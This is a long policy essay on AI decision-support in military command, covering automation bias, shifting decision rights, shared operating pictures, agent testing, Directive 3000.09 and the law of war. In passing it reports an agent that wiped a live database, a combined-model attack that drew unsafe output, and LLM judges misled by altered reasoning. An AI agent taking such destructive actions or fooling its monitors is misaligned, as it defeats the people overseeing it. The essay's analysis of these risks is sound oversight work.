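That result is discouraging for a ranked picture. An officer can learn to question a prompt when it appears, but she gets no reminder to check when a prompt is missing. A fixed routine might help more than general advice. For example, before every order to shell a riverbank, she could search all reports for schools, clinics and shelters in the area, whatever the software had ranked first. This suggestion is untested, and it would work only if the search covered the reports that the software had ranked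 low.

Surprisingly, adding a second person didn't help either. The pair shared a screen and an automated aid, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Each may have assumed that the other was watching. An officer who countersigns a colleague's approval at the end of a busy shift is in much the same position.

In an independent second look, a second officer would examine the original reports and write down her judgement before seeing the software's recommendation or her colleague's decision. If each officer missed two errors in three, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 44 per cent of errors (2/3 × 2/3). If they missed the same errors, for example because the same blurred photographs misled them both, they would still miss 67 per cent. This takes twice as many people, so a headquarters would probably keep it for decisions that could kill civilians or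 its own troops.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people wait for an AI's advice, ask for it, or decide for themselves first. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The 199 participants were members of the public making decisions about food, a task very different from working in a headquarters under attack.

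If an officer has 36 seconds to review a strike, a mandatory ten-second delay would stop her from approving it in one second, but it wouldn't give her any more evidence. The delay would also be dangerous for a Patriot crew with a minute to act. A pause makes most sense when the target is a fixed building, and it should come with a task, such as entering the date of the latest photograph.

### Planted errors

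Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly insert false recommendations among the real ones. This would keep staff alert and measure how often they catch false recommendations, which an approval rate alone does not show.

Suppose officers reject 1 per cent of real recommendations, never reject a correct one, and catch seven of 20 planted errors. They seem to catch 35 per cent of errors, so the software's real error rate would be about 2.9 per cent (1 / 0.35). With only 20 planted errors, anything from about 1.7 to 6.5 per cent would be plausible. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, the estimate will overstate the share of errors that officers catch and understate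 the software's error rate.

To test for omissions, the organisers would have to hide information, for example by moving a known report about a shelter down to the fourth page, and record whether anyone found it before the commander gave her order. This would be safe in an exercise, but in a real operation it could get people killed, as could a false target that the software failed to withdraw in time. Five planted recommendations an hour would also take up three minutes of the officer's time, and staff who knew about them might dismiss a strange but genuine report as another test.

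## How deciding authority can move from commanders to software

An officer can check every recommendation on her screen and still have little say over which ones appear there. How much say she has depends on how her headquarters divides its work, and software can change that division without anyone changing the formal chain of command.

*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) compares ways of running a force by who holds the decision rights, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Decision rights belong to whoever other people accept as the authority on a question. That acceptance can come from law or rank, but also from habit, merit or force of personality, so the person who settles a question may not be the one named in the regulations. For example, a colonel may have the formal right to choose a route while everybody follows the sergeant who drove through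 the area yesterday.

Decision rights matter most in this scheme because they largely determine who talks to whom, and so who learns what. But they can also shift in response to events. When a platoon is ambushed, its leader reacts first and informs headquarters afterwards, which may mean making a decision the plan had assigned to someone else. Most modern armies want the leader to do this, because he can see the enemy and headquarters can't. Software can also take over decisions without anyone planning it, but for weaker reasons, such as being faster than the officer who used to make them.

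Richard and colleagues apply the scheme to AI agents and argue that agents shift all three dimensions at once, often without any decision by the organisation. Their five scenarios cover a naval task group, campaign planning, coordination between echelons, a coalition, and the allocation of units. The scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate how authority could move but are not evidence that it has moved in any real headquarters.

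Authority could move from commanders to software in five ways. The software can choose the sources, reorder the priorities, present its own guesses as observations, replace conversations between staff officers, and put the same error on every unit's map.

### Sources, priorities and staff conversations

In the naval scenario, the system that keeps the warships' shared picture also chooses which sensors to query. Staff officers would otherwise make that choice, and it limits what the admiral can consider later. If the only patrol aircraft spends the morning in the west, she will have no fresh evidence from the east. Alberts and Hayes count a choice as a decision even when the person making it is unaware of it, but here the staff may not know that there was a choice to make.

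Reordering priorities is a form of control. Alberts and Hayes treat setting or changing an operation's intent as command, and changing roles, tasks and resources once the operation has begun as control. In the scenario about echelons, a system reorders priorities as a campaign develops, and each change at one level produces new tasks at the levels below. The commander's intent stays as she wrote it, but she may no longer know which assumptions determine what her units do first.

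Delegating control to software doesn't always mean losing authority. Commanders have delegated control to their staffs for centuries, and this is legitimate as long as the adjustments stay within limits the commander has set. Setting those limits for software is difficult. In the unit allocation scenario, the system proposes two transfers that look alike in a database. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A general permission to reassign units would cover both, so a commander who wants to make the more dangerous decision herself needs a rule that distinguishes them.

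Software can also replace conversations in which people used to catch contradictions. In the planning scenario, an agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and combines their answers. Each answer is sound by itself, but they assume different unit positions and timetables. Human planners might discover this when the logistics officer asks the strike planner when he needs the fuel, but that conversation doesn't happen if software does the coordinating.

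Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a team led by US Army researchers, describe formal versions of such conversations that armies use. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back-brief, they explain how they will carry out their tasks, including routes, timings and risks. The team cites the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq as an example of what can happen without these briefings. Units there relied on radio instead of briefing one another face to face, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake, though a single battle can't show that briefings would have prevented the attack.

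A back-brief written by an AI agent would be of little use, even though the agent could write it in seconds. The commander uses a back-brief to find out whether the company commander has understood her, and a fluent summary by software doesn't show that he has.

In the coalition scenario, each country's system reports to a shared one, which combines the answers for everybody. Engineers may see connecting another country's system as a routine technical task. But that country's officers then receive much of their information about allies through the shared software, possibly without any national authority having agreed to this change in how governments communicate.

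### A fishing boat across three watches

The remaining routes are easier to follow in a single example. Suppose the warships' system keeps its picture through three watches, which are four-hour shifts each worked by one team of officers. The setting comes from Richard and colleagues, but the boat and all the numbers are invented.

At 02:10 a frigate's radar picks up a small vessel travelling at 12 knots, and at 02:40 it loses the vessel behind an island. The system compares the track with past traffic and reasonably estimates a 70 per cent chance that the vessel is a fishing boat anchored for the night. The watch officer is busy with another contact and never classifies the vessel herself.

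The next watch takes over at 04:00. The system has one patrol aircraft to assign. Because its memory now lists a fishing boat behind the island, it doesn't count the area as a gap in coverage and sends the aircraft elsewhere. Nobody reports the boat leaving, so the system raises its confidence that the boat is still there.

Not seeing the boat in open water would be evidence that it had anchored if an aircraft had searched there. If such a search would find a moving boat 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing would be five times as likely if the boat had anchored (a probability of 1) as if it were still moving (0.2). The odds that it had anchored start at 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and multiplying by five raises them to about 11.7, which is a probability of 92 per cent. But the aircraft never searched there, so the probability should have stayed at 70 per cent, or fallen to allow for the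 chance that the boat had anchored and since left.

| Watch | New observations | Entry in the system's memory | What the entry led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 04:00 | A radar contact, lost at 02:40 | Probably a fishing boat at anchor, 70 per cent | No officer classified the vessel |
| 04:00 to 08:00 | None, and no search | Fishing boat at anchor, 92 per cent | The aircraft went elsewhere |
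| 08:00 to noon | None | Fishing boat at anchor | A supply ship's route past the island |

At 08:40 the officer of the morning watch sees a neutral symbol with no question mark and sends a supply ship past the island. By then the vessel shown by the symbol could be 72 nautical miles away if it had kept moving at 12 knots, or it could have spent the night laying mines in the channel. The officer is responsible for choosing the route, but that choice depended on the vessel being a fishing boat, and no officer on any watch had decided that it was.

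The three watches agree, so the headquarters would do well on a simple measure of shared awareness. But their agreement also makes the mistake harder to find, because the morning officer has no conflicting note to make her question it. The earlier remedy of labelling each entry as observed or inferred would help her, as would a rule that only a named officer can remove the question mark from a vessel's identity.

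If a helicopter finds the anchorage empty at 09:15, the system must change the symbol and also trace the aircraft's schedule, the supply ship's route and any summaries it has sent to other ships. Harm can continue until every copy of the entry has been corrected. Richard and colleagues cite research in which an agent's memory held both old and corrected entries, and the agent couldn't tell which was authoritative.

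### The same error on every ship

If five ships share this picture, all five have the fishing boat on their maps. Organisation theorists call such a group tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part immediately affects the others. *The Failed Thermostat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) explains that tight coupling saves time and speeds up decisions in predictable conditions, while loose coupling helps an organisation keep working after damage.

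Suppose each of the five ships identifies vessels by itself and gets one in ten wrong, and that their mistakes are unrelated. For any one vessel, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one ship is wrong, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five are. If the ships instead rely on a shared picture that gets one vessel in 25 wrong, the average number of mistaken ships per vessel falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But all five ships are then wrong together about one vessel in 25, and no crew has a reason to object.

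Crews have similar training and sensors, so their mistakes would overlap, and separate judgement would help less than if their mistakes were independent. Separate judgement also helps only if it reaches the person who needs it. In 1988 the captain of USS Sides judged correctly that the airliner USS Vincennes shot down was no threat, but Vincennes never received his assessment. A Patriot battery working in isolation shot down a British Tornado, and a shared picture might have saved the aircraft's crew.

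AI agents may strengthen the coupling. Richard and colleagues write that an error can seem more authoritative each time another agent relays it, and that its spread depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. They also warn that systems built on the same one or two underlying models can fail together. If several suppliers use the same models, buying agents from all of them would give less protection than the number of suppliers suggests. A headquarters might get more protection by having one ship or officer keep a separate plot from raw reports and compare it with the common picture every few hours.

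### Freer junior leaders or closer direction

A shared picture could move authority down to junior leaders as well as up to generals. The US Army's stated philosophy is mission command, in which senior commanders give the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Alberts and Hayes argue that units with enough shared awareness can coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders, provided that their people understand the intent and the possible courses of action, trust one another and are highly competent. A common display doesn't replace preparation such as the several meetings Admiral Nelson held with his captains before Trafalgar to discuss his plan.

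Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that AI filtering would help junior leaders act independently. Extra information improves decisions only up to a point, and beyond that makes them worse. They would therefore send large amounts of data up the chain and only short, relevant guidance down it. A battalion commander would get one message instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges. It would say that the main supply route is compromised and recommend another within four hours.

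The message would save her a lot of reading, but it includes a choice of route as well as a summary. If one of the 40 updates mentioned a cracked pier on the recommended route, she could object only if she knew about it. Matei and Reed want higher headquarters to keep access to the full data while tactical units see only what they need. A junior leader could then gain the formal right to choose while losing some of the knowledge needed to choose well.

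Commanders' best safeguard is a process developed by three French specialists. It starts with the commander's usual list of priority questions, limited to three to five. Software issues automatic alerts for simple questions, such as whether a bridge is damaged, while people help judge complicated ones, such as whether the enemy is changing its posture. Staff review the alerts and adjust the thresholds that trigger them. This lets the commander keep control of part of the ranking, although it can't help with a danger she didn't think to ask about.

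Matei and Reed also acknowledge that a detailed picture may tempt senior leaders to closely supervise every tactical decision. A general who can watch a platoon's drone video may start directing the platoon. Alberts and Hayes consider such close direction better suited to slow-changing problems, where planners have time to find the best overall answer, than to fast-changing ones. A division could sensibly decide how to share five fuel convoys among its brigades, but not how a platoon should respond to an ambush.

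Leaders can also be wrong about which kind of problem they face. In the 1930s the French believed they understood how Germany would attack, and committed themselves to the fixed defences of the Maginot Line. A detailed map could make a general just as confident, even if the enemy positions it shows are out of date.

The risk of enemy disruption is a reason to delegate decisions to subordinates. Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, warns in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* that adversaries now aim to disrupt the information, communications and decision-making on which American forces depend. If a general had directed a company closely for months and the link then failed, the company's commander would have to decide alone with little practice. Delegation helps, though, only if he has also learned to work without the software's filtered picture.

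### The case for a smaller staff

Some analysts want to redesign the staff around the software. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), argues that staffs divided into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics have changed little in 200 years and are too slow. Jensen and Strohmeyer think smaller staffs with AI agents would plan faster and leave commanders more time to think ahead. They also expect that staffs unable to disperse and reorganise would fail or be destroyed in the opening attacks of a war with China.

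Three staff designs would put decision rights in different places. The Networked Staff keeps the existing sections but shrinks them, gives each its own AI agent and has people review the results. The Relational Staff turns most of the sections into clusters of agents that produce competing plans. The commander chooses among them, so much depends on her ability to ask the right questions. In the Adaptive Staff, a small human team works with a planning agent, while operations agents keep adjusting the plans to changes in readiness, supplies and the enemy's likely approach.

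Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, which American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes as the model that kept humans in the loop and concentrated on feedback. However, the design has one feedback loop between people and agents and another among the agents alone. In the second loop, agents could remove or change an option before an officer saw it, so having "humans in the loop" doesn't establish whether a person or an agent did so.

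The evidence for the ranking is weak. The researchers held three workshops with experienced officers and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate the designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. The Adaptive Staff came first with all three models. The models were presumably trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts, and it shows little about how officers would behave in a working headquarters. The report also states that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger ones. Supporting that claim would require a comparison of real staffs doing the same work.

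The Pentagon's AI office supported Jensen and Strohmeyer's study *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, according to the study's summary page. The page also lists Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI, which sells such software to the military. To their credit, Jensen and Strohmeyer call for several years of experiments with competing staff designs and for evaluation from outside the Pentagon.

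Matei and Reed more modestly propose reducing support personnel but keeping the senior officers who advise on life-and-death decisions. Their most persuasive reason is that large headquarters in Ukraine have been easy to find and attack, so software could save lives even if it only matched the clerks it replaced.

### What military writers object to

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that agents are not ready to support a reorganisation of this kind. They report that in experiments at the US Army War College, language models were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about terrain and distance, and at remembering over long periods. Agents perform series of such tasks without a person checking each one. Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that good staff officers "own" a problem because they know the soldiers who will suffer from their mistakes.

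Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises from July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI product. In one, a game set in the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took about 30 minutes to notice the problem. One of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the first answer had anchored the team's thinking, and that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

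In the other exercise, students wrote American policy for responding to a Chinese cyberattack and left out Taiwan. Neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned the island, and Donovan didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about a situation without precedent. That claim is much broader than this exercise can support, since the students missed Taiwan too. The exercise does suggest that software which works from a staff's own papers may miss what the staff missed.

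The paper calls its evidence anecdotal and doesn't compare these teams with similar ones that had no AI. The Pacific game used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a newer one might well have accounted for the resource limits. The player's deference is a more lasting problem, because people may defer more readily to a model that is usually right.

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives a fictional example of how deference to software could build up over years. A battlegroup commander trains with an AI agent called Niner+ throughout his career. When its assessment differs from that of his intelligence officer, a young captain he met a few weeks ago, he trusts the agent's. Over time he and the agent make the decisions, and the rest of the staff have less and less to do. Then the commander is killed, and his successor must either discard years of accumulated experience or rely on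 an agent that has more information about the battlegroup than she does. If she always follows its advice, the agent is effectively in command without having been formally appointed.

### Human staffs also filter, forget and defer

Defenders of the software can answer that much of this also happens in ordinary headquarters. Staff officers have always decided which reports justify interrupting a commander, and they issue orders in her name on specialised subjects she may know little about. Officers writing handover notes shorten "possibly a fishing boat" to "fishing boat", and captains keep quiet when a general seems certain. At Minab, according to anonymous officials, an analyst's correct remarks about the site remained for years in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

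Software can also log each report it received, each source it queried or ignored, and what each officer's screen showed and left out. People rarely keep such a record, and an officer who discards a message usually leaves no trace of her reasons. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend audit trails that show how agents reached their recommendations. With a good log, an investigator could find the minute when the fishing boat's identification stopped being shown as uncertain.

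This is a strong reply, but it depends on the log existing and on somebody using it. Richard and colleagues find that developers seldom record where each item in an agent's memory came from. Even a log that lists the items an agent used may not show which of them changed its behaviour. If a headquarters hides 380 reports an hour, as in an earlier example, the log grows by 9,120 hidden reports a day. A log of that size would be more useful to an inquiry after a disaster than to the officer on watch.

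The comparison with human staffs also leaves out scale. An officer who habitually ignores reports about schools affects one headquarters until she moves to another post. A ranking rule with the same fault affects every headquarters that runs the software until someone corrects it. But one correction can fix the rule everywhere, while retraining hundreds of officers takes years.

Observers could therefore compare an AI-supported staff with a conventional one in the same exercise to test whether software takes authority from commanders or only does what their staffs did before. The table gives the results that would favour each view.

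| What observers do | Result if authority has moved to software | Result if software only does the staff's old work |
|---|---|---|
| Ask officers on the third watch which entries somebody observed | They make more mistakes than officers using human handover notes | They do as well or better |
| Plant a conflict between the supply plan and the strike plan | The AI-supported staff misses it more often | Both staffs catch it about equally often |
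| Plant one false identification | It reaches more units and lasts longer | Someone corrects it everywhere sooner |
| Count the sources officers query against the software's advice | They rarely query any, even when its choice is poor | They do so when its choice is poor |

Settling the dispute over centralisation requires other measurements. Observers could count how often a general gives orders directly to units two or more levels down, before and after receiving the shared picture. They could also cut the communications link and see whether junior leaders act on the commander's intent or wait for the link to be restored.

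A trial that gives commanders the same reports in different sequences, like the one suggested earlier, could also show who is deciding. If their decisions to shell the riverbank depended on where the school report appeared, and they didn't notice that anything was missing, whoever set the ranking had made much of the decision. Observers would have to repeat the trial with rankings by different staff officers. If the commanders' decisions varied just as much, they had been sharing that decision with their staffs before the software arrived.

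## What testing and rules can guarantee

When the Department of War launched Agent Network, its planned network of AI agents for commanders, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, along with "aggressive timelines". It didn't name any test result that would delay or stop the project, so it could field the system whatever the tests showed and still claim to have kept its promise.

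An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For a battalion's battlefield management software, the claim might be that it puts at least 97 per cent of reports about civilians near a target on the first page. The evidence might be a test in which it did so for 495 of 500 such reports. The argument would have to show that those 500 resemble the reports the battalion will receive, that the software will behave the same way next month, and that the enemy can't easily fool it.

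Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part of the case for AI agents. Testers may collect plenty of accurate data, but from a system that has since changed or in conditions unlike a battle. The researchers also separate testing, which produces data, and evaluation, which judges the data against set criteria, from the decision to field a system. Whoever makes that decision also weighs cost, schedule and military need. If the old system is worse, a general might reasonably field a new one that fell short in evaluation, but she needs to know that it fell short.

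### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

For their August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices rely on. In summary, the assumptions are that testers can specify the system's behaviour, that this behaviour stays stable, that tests of the parts are a guide to how the whole system behaves, and that people can supervise it.

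Testers can't try every input, so they sort inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour and try one or two from each, along with cases at the boundaries. For a program that warns when fuel falls below 20 per cent, they might try 10, 19, 20, 21 and 80 per cent. An agent is harder to sample because its behaviour is a sequence of searches, tool calls and decisions, and two similar requests can lead to very different ones. It also picks some of its own inputs, and it may gain new databases or subagents after testing.

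Repeated trials are most informative when they are independent. An agent that keeps its memory between trials can carry a mistake from one to the next. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, but the trials fall into ten groups of ten, and all the trials in a group succeed or fail together. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, but the testers have only ten independent results, so the standard error is about 9.5 points.

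Test results also go out of date. Armies normally retest software when somebody changes it, but an agent's behaviour can change as its memory grows, even though the version number stays the same. Its goal may shift too. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether an agent still pursues the goal it was given, but Richard and colleagues found no standard measure.

Tests of separate parts can be a poor guide to how the whole system behaves. In an experiment the review cites, an attacker trying to get unsafe output from two AI models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. Tests of the whole system can also be unreliable. Another study the review cites found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

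Richard and colleagues identify the assumption about human supervision but don't assess it. They explain that assessing it would require experiments on people, like those with pilots and students, which their review didn't cover.

The review has other limits. Classified programmes may have better methods, and testers may use informal, unwritten ones. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no tests. They inferred from the nature of agents that the assumptions would weaken, but didn't measure by how much. A useful experiment would put an agent through conventional tests, use the results to predict its error rate in a large exercise, and compare the prediction with the actual rate.

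### Narrower guarantees for one system

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. Suppose a brigade has an agent that keeps the operating picture for the battalions at the river. It ranks reports, writes summaries and may ask for drone images. The tests and pass marks below are examples, and a real force would have to set its own.

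| Guarantee | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded role | Push the agent past a stated limit, such as 600 reports an hour | It warns the staff within a minute in at least 99 of 100 trials |
| Checks on the whole sequence of steps | Trace every first-page statement in 50 recorded runs | Each leads to a dated original report, and none counts an observation twice |
| Enforced limits on actions | Try 3,000 times to make it delete a report, send an order or move a drone without permission | A separate program blocks every attempt |
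| Measured variation between runs | Have it rank the same 400 reports 300 times | The school and bridge reports reach the first page every time |
| Approval that expires | Compare its first page each week with that of a copy frozen at approval | They share at least 18 of 20 reports; otherwise, or after 30 days, approval lapses |

The idea of a bounded role comes partly from automated driving, where developers state the weather, types of road and speeds for which they designed a car. For the brigade's agent, the conditions might be the number of reports, the length of radio failures, the share of false reports, the number of units and the age of the maps. With four settings for each, there are 1,024 combinations. As few as 16 well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of settings, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. Nobody has established that such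 faults are rare in agents. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers left out.

Tracing every step can reveal mistakes that a correct answer conceals. For example, the agent may correctly report that the bridge is unsafe, but only because it counted one scout's message three times, and next time the scout may be wrong. Fifty runs with 20 first-page statements each would give people 1,000 statements to trace, so testers may want to use another language model as a judge to do some of the work. Richard and colleagues warn that no such model performed well across every type of task in the first benchmark that experts had marked. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to pick out runs for people to examine, not to certify a system.

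A limit on actions is more dependable when a separate program enforces it. Engineers can prove some things about the rules before launch, for instance that no sequence of permitted actions deletes a report. The program then checks each action against the rules before the agent carries it out. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Washington Technology about a company whose agent wiped a live database, which a rule of this kind could have prevented. But engineers can't prove that the agent will respect the commander's intent, because nobody can state that intent precisely enough. Testing is also limited, since blocking 3,000 random attacks would show only that such attacks succeed less than about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a skilled attacker doesn't choose attacks at random.

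Testers have to score each important report separately over repeated runs, because an average can hide a consistent omission. Suppose ten of the 400 reports are important. One agent always shows nine of them but never the one about the school. Another shows each of the ten in 90 per cent of runs. Both average nine out of ten, but the first would leave the families out every time. At two minutes a run, 300 runs would take one machine ten hours. If the school report appeared in every run, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the agent would omit it in less than 1 per cent of runs, but only for that set of reports and that starting memory. They would have to repeat the test with other battles.

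Approval has to expire because the evidence behind it goes out of date. Comparing the agent with a frozen copy helps to reveal gradual change, which an alarm that compared each week only with the one before could miss. If the agent's success rate fell by 2 per cent of its value every week, an alarm set at 5 per cent would never sound, although after ten weeks the rate would be 18 per cent lower. A named officer has to investigate any difference from the frozen copy, because it could be a fault or something useful the agent has learned. If approval lapses during a battle, the brigade could switch to the frozen copy, which would lack some recent context but would still provide a picture from software that had passed its tests.

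Officers' supervision of the system needs to be tested separately. A brigade could plant errors in the system's output during an exercise and count how many its officers catch. How often they approve the output wouldn't show how well they catch errors.

### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers the picture

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires many of these precautions. Testers must try such weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, both before formal development and before fielding. They must approve a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the earlier approval.

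However, the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, it doesn't cover software that only displays, ranks or summarises reports. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds and ranks possible targets, as long as an operator selects which to attack. The same ranking program could therefore be covered when it is part of a missile launcher but not when it runs in a headquarters.

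CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This could extend the directive's testing duties to a platform such as Maven. It probably wouldn't require the senior officials' review, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the department to update its definitions, and warns that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

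The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and tells the chief digital and AI officer to issue guidance on testing it, but leaves the details to that guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The principles, which the department adopted in 2020, call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing throughout its life. They apply to the department's AI in general, so they could cover an operating picture, but they set no acceptable error rate. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a later Pentagon order requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

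In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how the Pentagon would prevent a "compressed" rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies.

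According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also calls for reliable, robust and controllable AI. It holds commanders at every level accountable, but the obligations it lists there concern censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. Other rules would have to settle who is responsible for a misleading operating picture.

American targeting doctrine may matter more than the directive for this kind of software, because it sets out how forces choose what to attack. The department revised it in April 2026 but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in an article that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes current practice, in which a person starts each action, and expected future systems, in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. It also warns that relying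 on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may describe current practice but not the systems the doctrine plans for.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war applies to an attack whatever software the attacker used, so it covers decisions based on an operating picture even if the directive doesn't cover the picture. *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch's response to the strike on the school at Minab, sets out the main duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. They may not attack even a military target if the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate to the expected military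 gain. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy group, but these rules are widely accepted. They appear in a 1977 treaty that the United States hasn't ratified, so the group relies on customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew with a minute to stop a missile can check less than a planner with a week to study a building. Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can list in seconds every target whose latest photograph is more than a year old, planners can hardly claim they could not find them. They could still argue that they had too few analysts or satellites to get new photographs of them all.

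The law generally judges a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, but when software ranks that information, it can be unclear what counts as available. The report about the families is in her headquarters' computers, but on a page she hasn't opened. Whether a court excused her might depend on whether it considered only what she saw or also what a quick search would have found. Routinely searching for schools, clinics and shelters would remove much of this uncertainty, if the brigade recorded the results.

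These duties don't set an acceptable error rate. Attackers using a system that is right 99 per cent of the time must still check the next building if they feasibly can, and a mistaken strike isn't necessarily unlawful if they took every feasible precaution. Human Rights Watch recommends that forces never base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations. That is sensible, but almost any headquarters could claim to comply because an officer still gives approval. A more useful rule would require the officer to record what evidence they examined apart from the recommendation.

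### International positions and CSET's advice

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. It also holds that decision-support software should help people make the judgements the law requires of them, without replacing those judgements. This second position is more relevant to an operating picture, but it leaves open how to tell help from replacement when software selects what an officer reads.

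In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in general, which affirmed that international law applies to these systems throughout their life cycle. The Secretary-General collected governments' views on the subject in 2025. That year a large majority of states voted for further work towards rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China did not. The countries with the most advanced military AI have therefore accepted few new international commitments on it.

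Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect how a battlefield management system ranks reports. States haven't agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the usual proposals concern weapons that choose and attack targets themselves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, so policymakers should specify which systems they mean. It treats decision support separately from weapons. The dangers of decision support include the way a display frames a choice, the tendency to favour action over waiting, and automation bias. A rule requiring a person to fire the weapon wouldn't remove any of these.

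In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advise forces to define the scope of each decision-support system's use, train its users, and keep looking for problems such as biased data. CSET's earlier work on automation bias recommends qualification standards for users, consistent interface design, and regular policy reviews as an organisation's technology changes.

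The defined scope that CSET recommends is close to the bounded role in the testing review, and CSET's advice on training and interfaces covers some of the supervision that the review left out. But these recommendations are about how to manage a system, and a force that followed all of them would still have to decide how many missed reports to accept.

### When delay costs lives

Military leaders' serious objection to all this testing is that soldiers may die while they wait for a useful system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to defences against drones in a September 2026 memo. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the task force responsible, who said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled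 counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a revised text in November.

In a September memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He gave each obstacle an owner and a deadline, and asked for legal reviews of weapons within 10 days. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, but the argument for weighing the risk of delay applies equally to an operating picture that could warn a platoon of an ambush.

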